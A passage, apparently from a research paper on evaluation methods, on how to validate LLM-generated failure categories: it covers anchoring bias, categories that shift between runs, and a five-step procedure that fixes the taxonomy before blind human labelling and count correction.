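In open grouping, the interpreter model both creates the categories and assigns failures to them. A human-labelled sample can show how many failures people would put in the model's category "Incorrect time", but not whether the category is useful. People who see the model's list first may also find it hard to think of a different one. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* cites an experiment by Choi and colleagues (2024) in which analysts who saw a model's topics produced different topic lists from analysts who hadn't.

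A more basic problem is that the categories being counted may keep changing. The qualitative judge can produce "Incorrect time" in one run and separate categories for wrong days and arrival times in the next. Human labels for the first set of categories can't correct counts for the second. If the researcher merges or splits categories after seeing the human labels, the sample no longer measures the model's error on the categories in the final report.

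Ludwig and colleagues discuss the general case, in which a researcher can't say what a correct label would be. Defining the category as whatever a particular model puts in it would make the count correct by definition, but the count would change with the model and prompt, and would describe the model's behaviour rather than the failures. Ludwig and colleagues recommend comparing the model's labels with experts' labels to work out what the concept means.

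For failure analysis, the practical remedy is to fix the taxonomy before drawing the human sample:

1. Set aside some failures for developing the categories. People read part of this set and note their own reasons before they see the model's list.
2. Write the final taxonomy, with a definition for each category, rules for borderline cases and an "other" category.
3. Have the annotator model label all the remaining failures with this taxonomy.
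4. Draw a random sample of those failures, and have at least two people label it without seeing the model's labels or explanations.
5. Correct each category's count, separately for each system if the study compares systems.

ErrorMap already fixes its categories before assigning errors to them, but the qualitative judge would need a second pass.

The "other" category lets people indicate that a failure fits none of the model's categories. If they put 40 of the 200 failures there and the model put only 4, the taxonomy is probably missing an important kind of failure. The researcher should then revise the taxonomy, have the model label everything again, and draw a new sample for people to label.
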